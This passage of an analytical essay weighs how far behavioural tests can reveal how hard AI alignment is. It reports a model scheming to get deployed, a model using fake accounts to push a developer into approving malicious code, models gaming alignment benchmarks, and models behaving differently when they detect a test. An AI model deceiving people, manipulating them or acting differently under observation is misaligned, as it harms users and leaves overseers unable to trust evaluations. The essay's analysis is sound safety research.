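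A speed-up measured today is also only indirect evidence about takeoff speed, which depends on whether AI's judgement about what to investigate will improve faster than good ideas become harder to find. Nobody can observe this yet. The growth of the speed-up may be a better clue than its current size. When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, its forecasts became later, because those two figures imply slower growth than occurs in most runs that match only the November figure. Forecasters might therefore learn more from repeating the same measurement every few months than from one very thorough assessment.

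### Why alignment difficulty is hard to test

The ten-level scale introduced in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* helps explain why good evidence on alignment is scarce. It builds on a suggestion by Chris Olah of Anthropic that the problem could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. The levels differ in which methods would be enough to align AI, and therefore in what developers would see if those methods fell short.

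| Levels | What would be enough | What developers would see without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Careful training with human or AI feedback | Visible mistakes and crude shortcuts, which they can usually patch |
| 4–5 | Better oversight of work that people can't check unaided | Good behaviour except where a lie would escape immediate notice |
| 6 | Tools that detect deception inside the AI | Good behaviour until the AI can carry out a long-term plan |
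| 7 | Experiments on dangerous AI that they can still contain | AI that resists attempts to retrain it |
| 8–9 | New theory, or a replacement for today's AI methods | Fixes that work on weaker systems and fail on stronger ones |
| 10 | Nothing | No method that ever works |

Developers should expect an AI to behave well in a test if alignment is very easy, but also if its difficulty is at level 6. Suppose that a behavioural test exposes the problem in half of the hard cases, and that in the other half the AI behaves just like an aligned one. The AI then fails the test a quarter of the time. Each failure proves that alignment is hard and leads the funder to switch to a slowdown, which raises the value from 5 to 9, so the test is worth 1.0. A pass lowers the probability of hard alignment only from 50% to 33%, and the funder carries on with technical work as it would have done without the test,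 so a pass adds no value.

Developers can destroy that value by training a model to pass the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. If training removed every visible failure but left the hidden ones, the test in the example would have no value.

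A failure in a real test is also harder to interpret than one in the example. In 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research told OpenAI's o1-preview to pursue a goal above all else, and the model reasoned that it should choose the answer most likely to get it deployed. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* treats this as a sign that failures at level 4 or above are possible. But it considers the result only limited evidence of how hard alignment is in practice, because the researchers set up the situation deliberately and left out many ordinary safeguards.

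More recent evidence is more worrying but just as disputed. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising that they were being tested. Better training would suggest that alignment is at one of the easier levels, where developers can patch the mistakes they see. If the models behaved well only because they recognised the test, the improvement would be weak evidence about difficulty and might even suggest a harder level.

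Anthropic found that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without one, a reader can't tell how much to discount the good results.

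Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists reasons the company could be wrong. Models might recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it asked for no redactions.

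The finding that "the risk is low" should hardly change the probability that alignment is hard, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe would be low-risk at any of the ten levels. An official might easily misread it as a sign that alignment is easy. In the three-action model, a test with so little bearing on difficulty would be worth nothing. Raising the accuracy of such tests from 60% to 80% would be worth 1.0, while raising the accuracy of a timeline forecast from 80% to 90% would add only 0.3. A funder could therefore have good reason to pay for better alignment tests even if it would not pay for the results of today's. Researchers could start by using Anthropic's internal measurements to compare how a model behaves when it thinks it is in a test and when it doesn't.
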